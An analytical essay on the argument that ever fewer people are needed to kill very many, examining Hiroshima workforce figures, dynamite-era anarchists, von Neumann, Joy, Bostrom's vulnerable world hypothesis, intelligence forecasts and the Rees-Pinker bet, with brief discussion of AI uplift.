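# The long-run trend in how few people are needed to kill very many

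## What exactly is said to be falling?

Many writers on war, terrorism and technology hold that the number of people needed to kill thousands, or millions, has fallen over the past two centuries and will fall further. On this view, killing on this scale once took an army, later took the crew of one aircraft, and may in time take one person with the right equipment. The argument dates from the nineteenth century, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken it up. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, write that one motivated person could potentially use AI to do what used to take teams of experts and considerable resources.

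A good deal of policy depends on whether this is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future invention let ordinary individuals kill on that scale, societies could protect themselves against such inventions in general only with far more preventive policing and global governance than they have now. He leaves open whether any such invention is coming, but thinks nobody should be confident that none is. Others think the trend is weak, or expect practical obstacles and better defences to cancel it. People disagree partly because "how many people it takes" can mean at least three different numbers, and one can fall without the others.

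### Three numbers

*Deaths per attacker* is the number of people killed in an attack divided by the number who knowingly took part in it. If four people kill 200, the figure is 50. It can be calculated only for attacks that have happened.

*Minimum group size* is the smallest number of people who could cause a given number of deaths using goods and knowledge publicly available at a given date. It describes what is possible, so it applies even to years in which nobody tried. The minimum depends on the death toll chosen. It has long been one person for ten deaths, but perhaps no private group of any size could kill ten million people today. Writers who expect catastrophe are mostly concerned with tolls in the thousands and above.

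The *capable population* is the number of people who could cause that toll, alone or as part of a group. The crews of nuclear-armed submarines already belong to it, but the argument is about everyone else. A fall in minimum group size usually enlarges the capable population, but how much depends on who the group's members have to be. If three people suffice but all three must be among the best specialists in the world, the capable population stays tiny. It can also grow while the minimum stays the same, because more people go to university or can afford a laboratory. A fall from two people to one is a bigger change than it looks, because a person who can act alone no longer has to find a companion who shares the aim.

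Deaths per attacker can stay flat while the minimum group size falls. Suppose, for illustration, that killing a thousand people takes ten trained people in one decade and only one in the next, that 200,000 people have the training, and that one trained person in a million would want to do it. The expected number of willing people is then 0.2, and there is about a four-in-five chance that none exists. The attacks in both decades are carried out by other people using older means, so deaths per attacker probably do not change, even though the minimum has fallen tenfold. If the number of trained people later reached five million, the expected number of willing ones would be five, and the record of attacks might change abruptly after a long period with no warning.

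Deaths per attacker may also jump even if the minimum number of people needed has not changed, because one group attacked a more crowded target than its predecessors with things that had been on sale for decades. So neither a flat record of attacks nor one very deadly attack settles whether the minimum is falling.

### Hiroshima: those who use a weapon and those who make it

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 shows how much the number of people needed depends on whom one counts. *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Missions* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) lists twelve men aboard the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. The City of Hiroshima estimates that roughly 140,000 of the about 350,000 people in the city had died by the end of 1945, but says nobody knows the exact number. That is nearly 11,700 deaths for each man on board.

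Both the number of attackers and the number of deaths can be disputed. Michiko Tanaka's newspaper report *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll* (2013) gives 88,978 confirmed deaths by the end of 1945, based on the city's long effort to trace the victims one by one. This is best treated as a minimum, since some families died together and many records were lost or never existed. Six aircraft besides the one that dropped the bomb took part in the mission: three reported on the weather over possible targets, one carried instruments, one carried a camera, and one waited on Iwo Jima as a spare. The museum's crew lists for all seven aircraft total 70 men.

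The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, built the bomb. Its workforce reached 125,310 in the middle of 1944, but the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), who examined its personnel records in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, points out that this familiar figure misses everyone who had already left or had yet to arrive. On the construction sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, between 17 and 20 per cent of workers left in an average month. Total hires to the end of 1946 came to about 610,000. Assuming a steady replacement rate of about 17 per cent a month, Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or about one American in 250, though he allows that the hiring totals may count some people twice. The National Park Service, in *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*, gives a similar figure of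 more than 500,000 over five years.

| People counted | Number | Deaths per person (140,000 dead) | Deaths per person (88,978 dead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of the Enola Gay | 12 | 11,700 | 7,400 |
| Crews of all seven aircraft | 70 | 2,000 | 1,270 |
| Project workforce at its peak | 125,310 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Everyone hired by August 1945 (estimate) | 485,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two lower rows leave out the fact that the same workforce also produced the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki three days later. Even so, the choice of whom to count changes the result by a factor of about 40,000, far more than any uncertainty about the number of dead.

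The right row depends on the question. Deaths per attacker covers only people who knew what they were taking part in, and most of the workforce did not. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists understood the purpose of the work; an Oak Ridge employee who asked at his job interview what he would be doing learned only that it was secret. A labourer who poured concrete at Hanford was therefore not an attacker in this sense, but he still counts towards minimum group size because somebody had to pour the concrete.

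A weapon's makers design and produce it, and its users carry out attacks with it. In 1945 the number of deaths that a handful of users could cause rose enormously. But the minimum group size for private people hardly changed, because a government owned the bombs and a private group would have had to build one or get one from a state. More than seventy years later, Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states and knew of no other group believed ever to have had a bomb.

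People who make a product for public sale are not counted in the minimum. Thousands of people may have helped to make a van or a mobile telephone, but its buyer does not need to recruit or persuade any of them. The minimum therefore falls when something that used to require a dedicated workforce becomes an ordinary purchase. This is why so much of the argument concerns *precursors*, ordinary products or materials that can also be turned into a weapon. The minimum can rise again when a government restricts the sale of a precursor, because this restores some of the work that buying it had made unnecessary.

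### Skill, money and time

More people can make up for less skill, money or time, and vice versa. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began paying young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. Three physicists spent a total of three person-years on the work over two and a half calendar years, and the laboratory's own experts apparently judged the design credible. They did not build the bomb, so their work does not show that the number of people needed fell from the wartime project's half a million to three. Most of the wartime workers built and ran the plants that produced the nuclear material, and skilled physicists do not remove the need for that work. On Wellerstein's chart of employment, the line that includes Los Alamos, where the wartime scientists designed the bomb, represents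 a couple of thousand people at most and is barely visible beside Oak Ridge and Hanford.

States have also traded people against time. The Manhattan Project went from little more than theory in late 1942 to a usable weapon in under three years, at a cost of about $2 billion, just under one per cent of what the United States spent on the whole war. South Africa ran its programme from the 1960s until cancelling it in 1989. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, describes a programme that could produce only one or two weapons a year at its peak and used a tiny fraction of the country's defence budget. South Africa accepted a slow pace and a small output in return for a small programme. It also started out knowing that a bomb would work, which the Americans had to find out.

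A claim that "fewer people are needed" therefore means little unless the other terms stay fixed. Bostrom's thought experiments are useful partly because he keeps the people, skill and time the same and varies only the death toll. In one, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a single bulky nuclear device. In another, they could make a biological agent able to kill billions from one release. He thinks the nuclear version might not threaten civilization, since most cities would probably survive, but the biological version would, since one success anywhere would be enough. The more harm a single incident can do, the less easy it has to be to endanger everybody. The sentence from Grey and Segerie instead changes several terms at once, replacing a team with one person and expertise with motivation, and dropping the considerable resources. Each of these changes might happen without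 the others. An AI system that saves a trained biologist six months of reading reduces the time needed, but may not help someone without the training.

Skill is the hardest of these terms to define, because much of it is *tacit knowledge*, learned by practice and by working beside others, which written instructions do not fully convey. Minimum group size is defined relative to what is publicly known, so publishing a method can lower it, but may lower it much less when the method depends on tacit knowledge. A larger group can help here, even if the extra labour isn't needed, because one of its members is more likely to have done something similar before.

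The number of attackers needed also depends on how well the target is protected. *Defensive diffusion*, the spread of protective tools and practices to the people and institutions that need them, raises the number required for a given death toll even if the weapon hasn't changed. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when an easy means of destruction appears and closing if protection against it becomes good enough and cheap enough. He doubts that such protection will always be possible, and gives nuclear weapons as a case where it may not be.

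### What each kind of evidence can measure

Deaths per attacker can be calculated from records of attacks. The most widely used is the Global Terrorism Database, which START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles from open sources. Its counting rules, described in START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), affect the result. Reports often disagree about how many attackers there were. START normally uses the figure that most independent sources give, or the lowest figure if there is no majority, and it records "at least 11 attackers" as 11. Understating the number of attackers overstates the deaths per attacker. The death toll also includes attackers who died, so an attack in which a suicide bomber kills two people is recorded as three deaths. Unless the bomber is subtracted, the ratio for that attack is 50% too high.

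START also marks attacks by individuals with no known group behind them, but it has done so systematically only for incidents after 1997 and only when the attacker was identified. It warns that many such attackers are never identified, which makes the field a poor guide to whether lone attackers are becoming more common. Our World in Data explains in *The Global Terrorism Database* that the database covers violence by non-state actors who pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal. It therefore excludes Hiroshima and massacres by people with purely private grievances.

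Even a perfect record would be hard to interpret, because deaths in attacks follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a few very large events account for much of the total. If 99 attacks kill five people each and a hundredth kills 3,000, the average is about 35. Somebody who studied only the first 99 would calculate an average of five and have no reason to doubt it. The average over a decade or so can therefore rise or fall because of a single event or its absence.

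The evidence for minimum group size is indirect. A successful attack gives an upper limit. If six people killed a given number of people using publicly available goods and knowledge, the minimum at that date was six or fewer. It may have been lower, since groups often include more people than they need. A failed plot shows only that one group, with its own skills and budget, did not succeed. Repeated failures by well-funded groups with trained members are better evidence that the barrier is high, though only for groups like them. State weapons programmes give a very loose upper limit, because governments use secret knowledge and may want an arsenal where an attacker would want one weapon.

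Experiments can come closer to measuring the minimum, but they cover less. The Livermore exercise tested design but not production. Modern trials of AI assistance typically measure *uplift*, which is how much a tool raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, and usually test only a single stage or a harmless substitute. A large uplift may leave the minimum unchanged if the stage tested was never the obstacle, but a modest one could matter a great deal if that stage was the only obstacle.

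Nobody has a list of the capable population, so researchers have to estimate it. They decide what skill and equipment a given death toll would take, then count the people who have them, using degrees awarded, professional licences or laboratory staff. Bostrom suggests background checks and licensing for some kinds of biological work, which would also make the count better. An error in deciding what is needed carries through to the total, so two researchers using the same statistics can differ a thousandfold if one thinks a doctorate is necessary and the other thinks a school laboratory course is enough. The count also includes everyone who could kill that many people, though nearly all of them never would. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice the *apocalyptic residual*, and he worries about its overlap with the capable population, but degrees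 and licences don't measure that overlap.

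## Who made the argument, and how does it run?

### Dynamite

In Chicago in the 1880s, dynamite enthusiasts claimed that it had made one man the equal of an army, and that he could carry a bomb in his pocket in perfect safety. Alfred Nobel had patented the explosive in 1867, and miners and builders used it widely. The claims were common around the International Working People's Association, an anarchist group that had at most five thousand members, according to the American broadcaster PBS. PBS adds that people both feared and exaggerated dynamite's properties.

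The anarchist writer Lucy Parsons made the boldest claim about numbers, in effect putting the minimum group size at one. In an 1884 appeal to homeless and unemployed men, she told them they could strike at the rich without an organization, which would only hold them back. They could rely on the means "which Science has placed in the hands of the poor man".

On 4 May 1886 someone who was never identified threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' meeting in Chicago's Haymarket Square. The bomb and the gunfire that followed killed seven policemen and at least four other people. Lucy's husband Albert, who edited an anarchist newspaper, stood trial with seven others. His speech to the court appears in *Life of Albert Parsons* under headings that call gunpowder the start of a new era and dynamite the emancipator of man. The comparison already suggests a trend in which each new explosive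 shifts power towards people who had none.

Albert Parsons also gave the court a reason to doubt this. In the text in the Haymarket Affair Digital Collection, he said he had only ever advocated force in self-defence, and he quoted a Chicago newspaper that wanted hand grenades thrown among striking sailors. So both sides could get explosives, but only one had police, courts and a militia. Illinois hanged him in 1887. Some later anarchists disown the whole idea. The periodical Black Flag calls the "cult of dynamite" alien to their tradition.

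### Von Neumann and the size of the earth

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, wrote about states rather than individuals, but later writers rely on several of his steps. He observed that people had used cheaper energy, better control of machines and faster communication to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things faster, because human reactions had not become quicker. Each advance therefore affected a larger area, and by the 1950s that area was approaching the whole earth. In war, he thought, attack had become so much stronger than defence that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might be decisive before anyone could devise an answer. He recalled a remark from the First World War that the admiral commanding the British fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon". His argument concerns how much damage one decision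 by a government or commander can do, and gives no reason to think that private people were gaining the same power.

Von Neumann also argued that nobody could pick out the dangerous technologies and ban them. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long, and military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years. A ban would need worldwide enforcement, and any authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the problem of conflict between states.

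Von Neumann expected the danger to develop quickly. He wrote that the globe was "dangerously small" for the explosive power that people would have by 1980, though he thought it presumptuous to forecast whether war would come. Some of his other forecasts were too bold. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be altering the climate on purpose. Fabius Maximus' annotated reprint, *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), points out that both remained far off more than sixty years later. In his closing lines, which appear in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, von Neumann warned that most first guesses about how technology will change society are wrong.

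### Joy, Rees and the individual

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, applied the argument to individuals in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that the weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials, protected information or large-scale work. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result *knowledge-enabled mass destruction*.

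Joy thought these technologies differed from earlier weapons in two ways. Companies were developing them for profit, so he expected them to spread through ordinary trade, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the earlier weapons. They could also copy themselves. Self-replication matters a great deal for minimum group size, because a weapon that multiplied by itself would not need most of the production work that occupied the Manhattan Project.

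Somebody would still have to make the first copy, which is harder than the phrase "knowledge alone" suggests. Joy pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, do not need mining or refining and that people can copy them freely, but this is much less true of tacit knowledge than of written instructions.

Joy's most vivid example was the man behind an American letter-bomb campaign that lasted 17 years, killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought it lucky that this man had trained as a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. He was assuming that the man could have mastered the biology and would still have wanted to kill afterwards. Joy also thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2026. His date for an intelligent robot, 2030, has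 not yet arrived.

The British cosmologist Martin Rees reached a similar view in *Our Final Century* (2003), and put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. He also bet the psychologist Steven Pinker on a narrower forecast about biological disaster. The fifty-fifty estimate was a personal judgement that covered nuclear war, accidents and environmental damage as well as malicious individuals. It is hard to check, because a 50 per cent risk spread evenly over the 97 years to 2100 is only about 0.7 per cent a year, which would leave an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026 unharmed. If the risk grows as technology advances, as Rees expected, surviving the early years is even weaker evidence against his estimate.

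Joy quoted two other estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of coming through. Like Rees's figure, these estimates covered every kind of danger, so none of the three shows how much of the risk comes from small groups.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, stated the trend as a law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He named it after Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep growing at a steady rate. The line usually circulates without a reference, and its date is uncertain. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* places it nearly twenty years after a remark Yudkowsky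 made in 1996. It dates from no later than 1 October 2015, when readers of the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) were joking about it.

Futurist Speaker presumes that Yudkowsky was joking too. The law's form supports this, since its interval comes from the computer industry and its unit from a school test. But the worry behind it was serious, because Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone.

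The law has no basis as a measurement. Yudkowsky offered no data for the one point or the eighteen months, and data would be hard to collect, because no one has ever destroyed the world and so the threshold isn't known for any year. Even people who take the idea seriously call it vague and ask why the step or the interval should stay constant. The law also reduces skill, money, materials and time to one number. A reader of Schneier on Security objected that he could probably find enough information online to design a nuclear bomb without being good at physics, but could never get the material.

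The arithmetic still shows more clearly than the other versions that the number of capable people can grow while the minimum group size stays the same. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people should score above 160, and about 180 million above 130. Under Yudkowsky's law, the threshold would take 45 years to fall from 160 to 130. If ability were the only obstacle, that fall would multiply the capable population about 700 times, and the minimum group size would be one throughout.

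### Bostrom's urn

In Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the argument does not depend on a steady fall in the number of people needed to kill very many, because a single discovery could overturn a long and reassuring record. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than care.

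His main illustration, "easy nukes", starts from a real event, the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that a bomb then turned out to need only glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could not have removed glass and metal from the world. It could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that when he had his idea.

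Bostrom's formal claim is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely enough to include an *apocalyptic residual* of people who would destroy civilization. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He also describes dangers from states that gain by striking first,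 from millions of people each doing slight harm, and from accidents, none of which depend on smaller groups becoming able to kill very many people.

Bostrom's two five-person cases, the small nuclear device and the biological agent, show how the number of attackers needed for devastation depends on how many people each attack kills. Devastation by death toll means killing 15 per cent of eight billion people, or 1.2 billion. If each nuclear device killed 140,000, the City of Hiroshima's estimate for 1945, that would take about 8,600 successful attacks, and so about 43,000 willing people in teams of five. The true figure would probably be higher, because Bostrom's imaginary device has a yield of only a few kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. But economic collapse might qualify as devastation long before the deaths did. In the biological case, a single team would be enough.

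One attack takes at least five people in both cases, but the number of willing people needed to devastate civilization differs by a factor of thousands. Bostrom thinks the biological version would probably destroy civilization within a few years, assuming at least one capable team wanted to do it. Whether one would depends on how many such people there are.

### The harm radius

Writers on AI sometimes present the trend as a growing "harm radius". A person with a stone can hurt one person nearby, with a bomb can kill a roomful, with a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and with AI might threaten everybody. The picture is persuasive because each example shows one person acting alone.

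This is fair for the stone, which its user just picks up. It is roughly fair for the bomb, since one person can sometimes make one from goods they can buy. It is wrong for the nuclear weapon, since the twelve men on the Enola Gay relied on a government and the hundreds of thousands of people who made the weapon. So the largest jump in the series so far comes at the step where the minimum size of a private group hardly changed.

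Unlike the makers of nuclear weapons, the makers of AI sell it to the public, so a user does not have to recruit them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still limit access by refusing requests or closing accounts. It loses that control over an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

AI also has no blast of its own and harms people through something else, such as a weapon it helps someone build or a computer system it helps someone enter. Its radius is therefore however far its user can reach with its help. Drawing AI as the largest circle assumes that it can supply the skill and labour that a weapon's makers used to supply, which is the point in dispute.

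### The shared argument

Put together, these versions give an argument with five premises and two conclusions. No single writer states all of it.

1. New technology keeps raising the number of people whom one successful attack can kill. (Empirical.)
2. Private people can cause a given death toll with fewer accomplices and less skill, money and time than before. (Empirical.)
3. A small share of people would kill on a very large scale if they could. (Empirical.)
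4. These people are not much less likely than others to obtain the means. (Empirical, and rarely stated.)
5. Defences, policing and controls on materials will not improve fast enough to make up the difference. (Empirical, but a forecast.)
6. Therefore, if development continues, an attack that kills very many people becomes extremely likely. (An inference from 1 to 5.)
7. Therefore societies should accept serious restrictions on research, trade or privacy to prevent it. (A value judgement, which also assumes that the restrictions would work.)

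The inference to 6 needs only a modest yearly risk that does not decline. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to deny one of the premises, or at least show that the yearly risk is tiny or falling.

The evidence is much stronger for the first premise than for the second, and the two are easy to confuse. Hiroshima supports the first but is little evidence for the second. Yudkowsky's law requires the second premise to hold as a historical trend. Bostrom's urn argument does not, because one discovery could suddenly make the premise true.

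The fourth premise gets the least attention. Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, but the people who acquire advanced skills are not a random sample. Years of study may filter out most of those who would misuse the skills, but someone who already intends harm may seek the training for that purpose.

Writers who accept much the same premises also disagree about what to do. Von Neumann thought bans on particular technologies were hopeless. Joy wanted people to give up some kinds of research, and was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He rejected protective shields, which he thought were at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. Bostrom thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would be disastrous. He would slow selected technologies and speed up protective ones,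 but does not think this could replace stronger policing and global governance.

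## What did security agencies forecast, and were they right?

Around the time Joy was writing, people who advise governments on war and terrorism took up the same idea. They wrote more about the next ten or twenty years than about the end of civilization, and several gave dates, some of which have now passed.

### The super-empowered individual

The term *super-empowered individual* comes from *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), a book on globalization by the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. It means a person whom technology lets do harm, or exert influence, on a scale that once only states could. Friedman's hopeful example was Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for a campaign against landmines that, according to Friedman, she had organized by e-mail. His example of a "super-empowered angry man" was Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. After al-Qaeda bombed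 two American embassies in Africa in 1998, the United States fired about 75 cruise missiles at bin Laden, and Friedman marvelled that a superpower had attacked one person as if he were a country.

Neither of them worked alone. Williams coordinated hundreds of organizations, and al-Qaeda had camps, money and many members. Friedman was describing how far one leader's decisions could reach, and that reach can grow even while it still takes a large group to kill very many people. Later writers often used his phrase to mean one person doing the killing alone.

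After the attacks of September 2001 the idea spread among military writers. John Robb, a former US Air Force officer, argued in *Brave New War* (2007) that technology and global networks were shrinking the group needed to fight a state. He thought that in perhaps as little as two decades one man might be able to declare war on the world and win. His evidence came mostly from sabotage. In 2004 insurgents spent about $2,000, by Robb's estimate, to attack an Iraqi oil pipeline, and Iraq lost some $500 million in exports. Those figures measure economic damage, not deaths. In an economy that depends on pipelines and networks, damage per attacker can rise steeply while deaths per attacker stay the same.

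T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, suggested in 2007 that super-empowered individuals and small groups might bring a new generation of warfare, and cited the 2001 anthrax letters as a possible first case. The letters killed five people and closed a Senate office building for months. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, so the case is weak evidence about what people without such a job could do.

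The Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which studies future wars, also adopted the idea. In a 2019 pamphlet on warfare up to 2050, it expected even individuals to be able to strike soldiers and civilians over very long distances. Nobody can judge that forecast for decades. It also concerns how far attackers can strike more than how many people they can kill, since a hacker who shut down a foreign hospital's computers would arguably fulfil it.

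### Global Trends

The most official forecasts came from the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies. From 1997, the council published a long-range forecast every four years, meant to give presidents a wider view of the coming term, according to the Wiener Zeitung's *Düstere Prognose für die Weltlage*.

*Global Trends 2030*, published in December 2012, named individual empowerment as one of four "megatrends", alongside the spread of power among states and networks, population change, and pressure on food, water and energy. The empowerment it described was mostly good news: less poverty, more education and better communications. Mathew Burrows, who directed the report, called it "more or less an optimistic story" a few weeks before the launch, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Rise of Individual Empowerment*. He also expected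 "much more lethal, much more destructive forces in terms of terrorism", particularly biological and cyber ones.

In the report, the council expected individuals and small groups to gain greater access to precision-strike weapons, cyber tools and biological weapons, which would let them commit large-scale violence, "a capability formerly the monopoly of states". It didn't say how many deaths count as large-scale. If 3,000 is enough, the nineteen hijackers of September 11 had already shown this capability in 2001, eleven years before the forecast. If the council meant hundreds of thousands, no private group has come close.

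The forecast still has about four years to run. Its predictions about access have held up fairly well for two of the three kinds of weapon. Small armed drones have spread to many armed groups, though the groups that strike over long distances, such as the Houthis in Yemen, hold territory and have had help from a state. Criminals have acquired serious cyber tools, and in 2021 one gang's attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast to close it for several days. There is no comparable public evidence for biological weapons. Wider access has not led to the predicted violence. Up to October 2026, no small group had used any of the three to kill thousands of people.

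The next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017), still discussed empowered individuals but gave more attention to disruption. The council still expected "more accessible technology to create weapons of mass destruction", but it also argued that empowered people would make countries harder to govern, because more of them could block or get round a decision. In one of its invented headlines, dated November 2018, a hacker halted online commerce by adding as much as $100,000 in credit or debt to people's payment accounts. The council offered this as an example of a sudden shock, so it should not be counted as a failed forecast. It does suggest that the council no longer saw a powerful individual mainly as a killer.

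The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, no longer listed individual empowerment among the main forces. It said most terrorist attacks over the next twenty years would probably use small arms and improvised explosives, because these are available, reliable and good enough. It added that artificial intelligence and biotechnology might open new ways to attack from a distance, and that terrorists would keep seeking weapons of mass destruction. This described the nine years since 2012 well, and was much more cautious than the earlier forecast about the monopoly of states.

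There has been no public edition since. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced that it was closing the Strategic Futures Group, whose main task, according to an ODNI fact sheet, was to write the report. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, accused the group of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects", according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Her office said that the draft for 2025 broke professional standards to push a political agenda. Former officials instead told the *New York Times* that what the draft said about climate change interfered with the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. ODNI still publishes a yearly survey of threats,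 but its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the year ahead.

### Two forecasts with deadlines

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. He reasoned that terrorist groups wanted a bomb, that nuclear material was poorly guarded in many places, especially the former Soviet Union, and that smugglers could get a device into the country. He also called such an attack preventable, because a bomb requires nuclear material and governments can lock that material up. No such attack had occurred by October 2026.

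Congress then set up a commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, the commission judged that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

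Whether the commission's forecast came true depends a little on the definition of a weapon of mass destruction. American criminal law includes ordinary bombs, and in 2013 prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using such a weapon in the attack, which killed three people. By that definition the forecast was bound to come true and so not worth making. The commission plainly had nuclear and biological weapons in mind, and terrorists used neither to kill large numbers. In 2013 someone mailed the poison ricin to American politicians, but the letters killed nobody. The worst chemical attack of the period, at Ghouta in Syria in August 2013, killed hundreds, but the United States and many other governments held the Syrian state responsible.

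Both forecasts failed, but a single miss at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster. A reader in 2004 might have thought Allison's estimate of 50 per cent and a sceptic's estimate of 2 per cent equally likely to be right. After ten years without the predicted attack, that reader should still give Allison's view about one chance in three. The commission's failed forecast adds less evidence than an independent one would, because Allison was a member of the commission.

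A bolder forecast has fared much worse. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told Congress that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at about 20 per cent a year. No such explosion has happened. If he had been right and the risk had stayed the same, the chance of reaching October 2026 without one would have been under 2 per cent.

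### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Unlike most forecasters, Rees bet money on his prediction. On Long Bets, a website for long-running public wagers, he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Both parties to a Long Bets wager stake the same amount and the winnings go to a charity, according to the essayist Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

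Rees believed that by 2020 thousands of people, perhaps millions, would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He was as afraid of lone "weirdos" with the outlook of computer virus writers as he was of organized terrorists, and he thought governments would enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws. His case rested on how many people could cause a catastrophe, while the bet was about whether one would occur.

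Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021), an article he and Rees wrote together, also records his arguments that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to wreck complicated plots, and that an extreme event which has never happened probably won't happen soon. Rees answered that a few rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, so a long run of gains can make people overconfident.

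The timing also favoured Pinker. Rees had been writing about these dangers since 2002, and by 2017 most of the period had passed without a catastrophe, but the site's rules still gave Pinker even odds. If the chance of a catastrophe over the whole eighteen years had been 50 per cent, with the same risk every year, the chance in the last three and a half years would have been only about 13 per cent.

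COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors recorded the first cases. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men immediately agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak.

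In 2022 they agreed on a test. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The list included the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Chinese, American and European disease-control agencies. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that their own wording was too vague to settle the bet, so they had borrowed the criterion and deadline from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved to "No" at the deadline, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

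Pinker won the bet based on what agencies had said, which is a poor guide to where the virus came from. Ridley had predicted that most of the eleven agencies would take no position, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Shortly before the deadline, both Pinker and Rees thought it more likely than not that the event Rees had predicted had taken place. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees thought the odds had tilted the same way.

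Evidence since then has not settled the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group of 27 experts found that the weight of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it called the question inconclusive because it had not received much of the information it needed to judge the laboratory hypothesis. Virologists lean more firmly toward an animal origin, according to NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026). The earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Researchers found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market, but nobody has found an infected animal from there.

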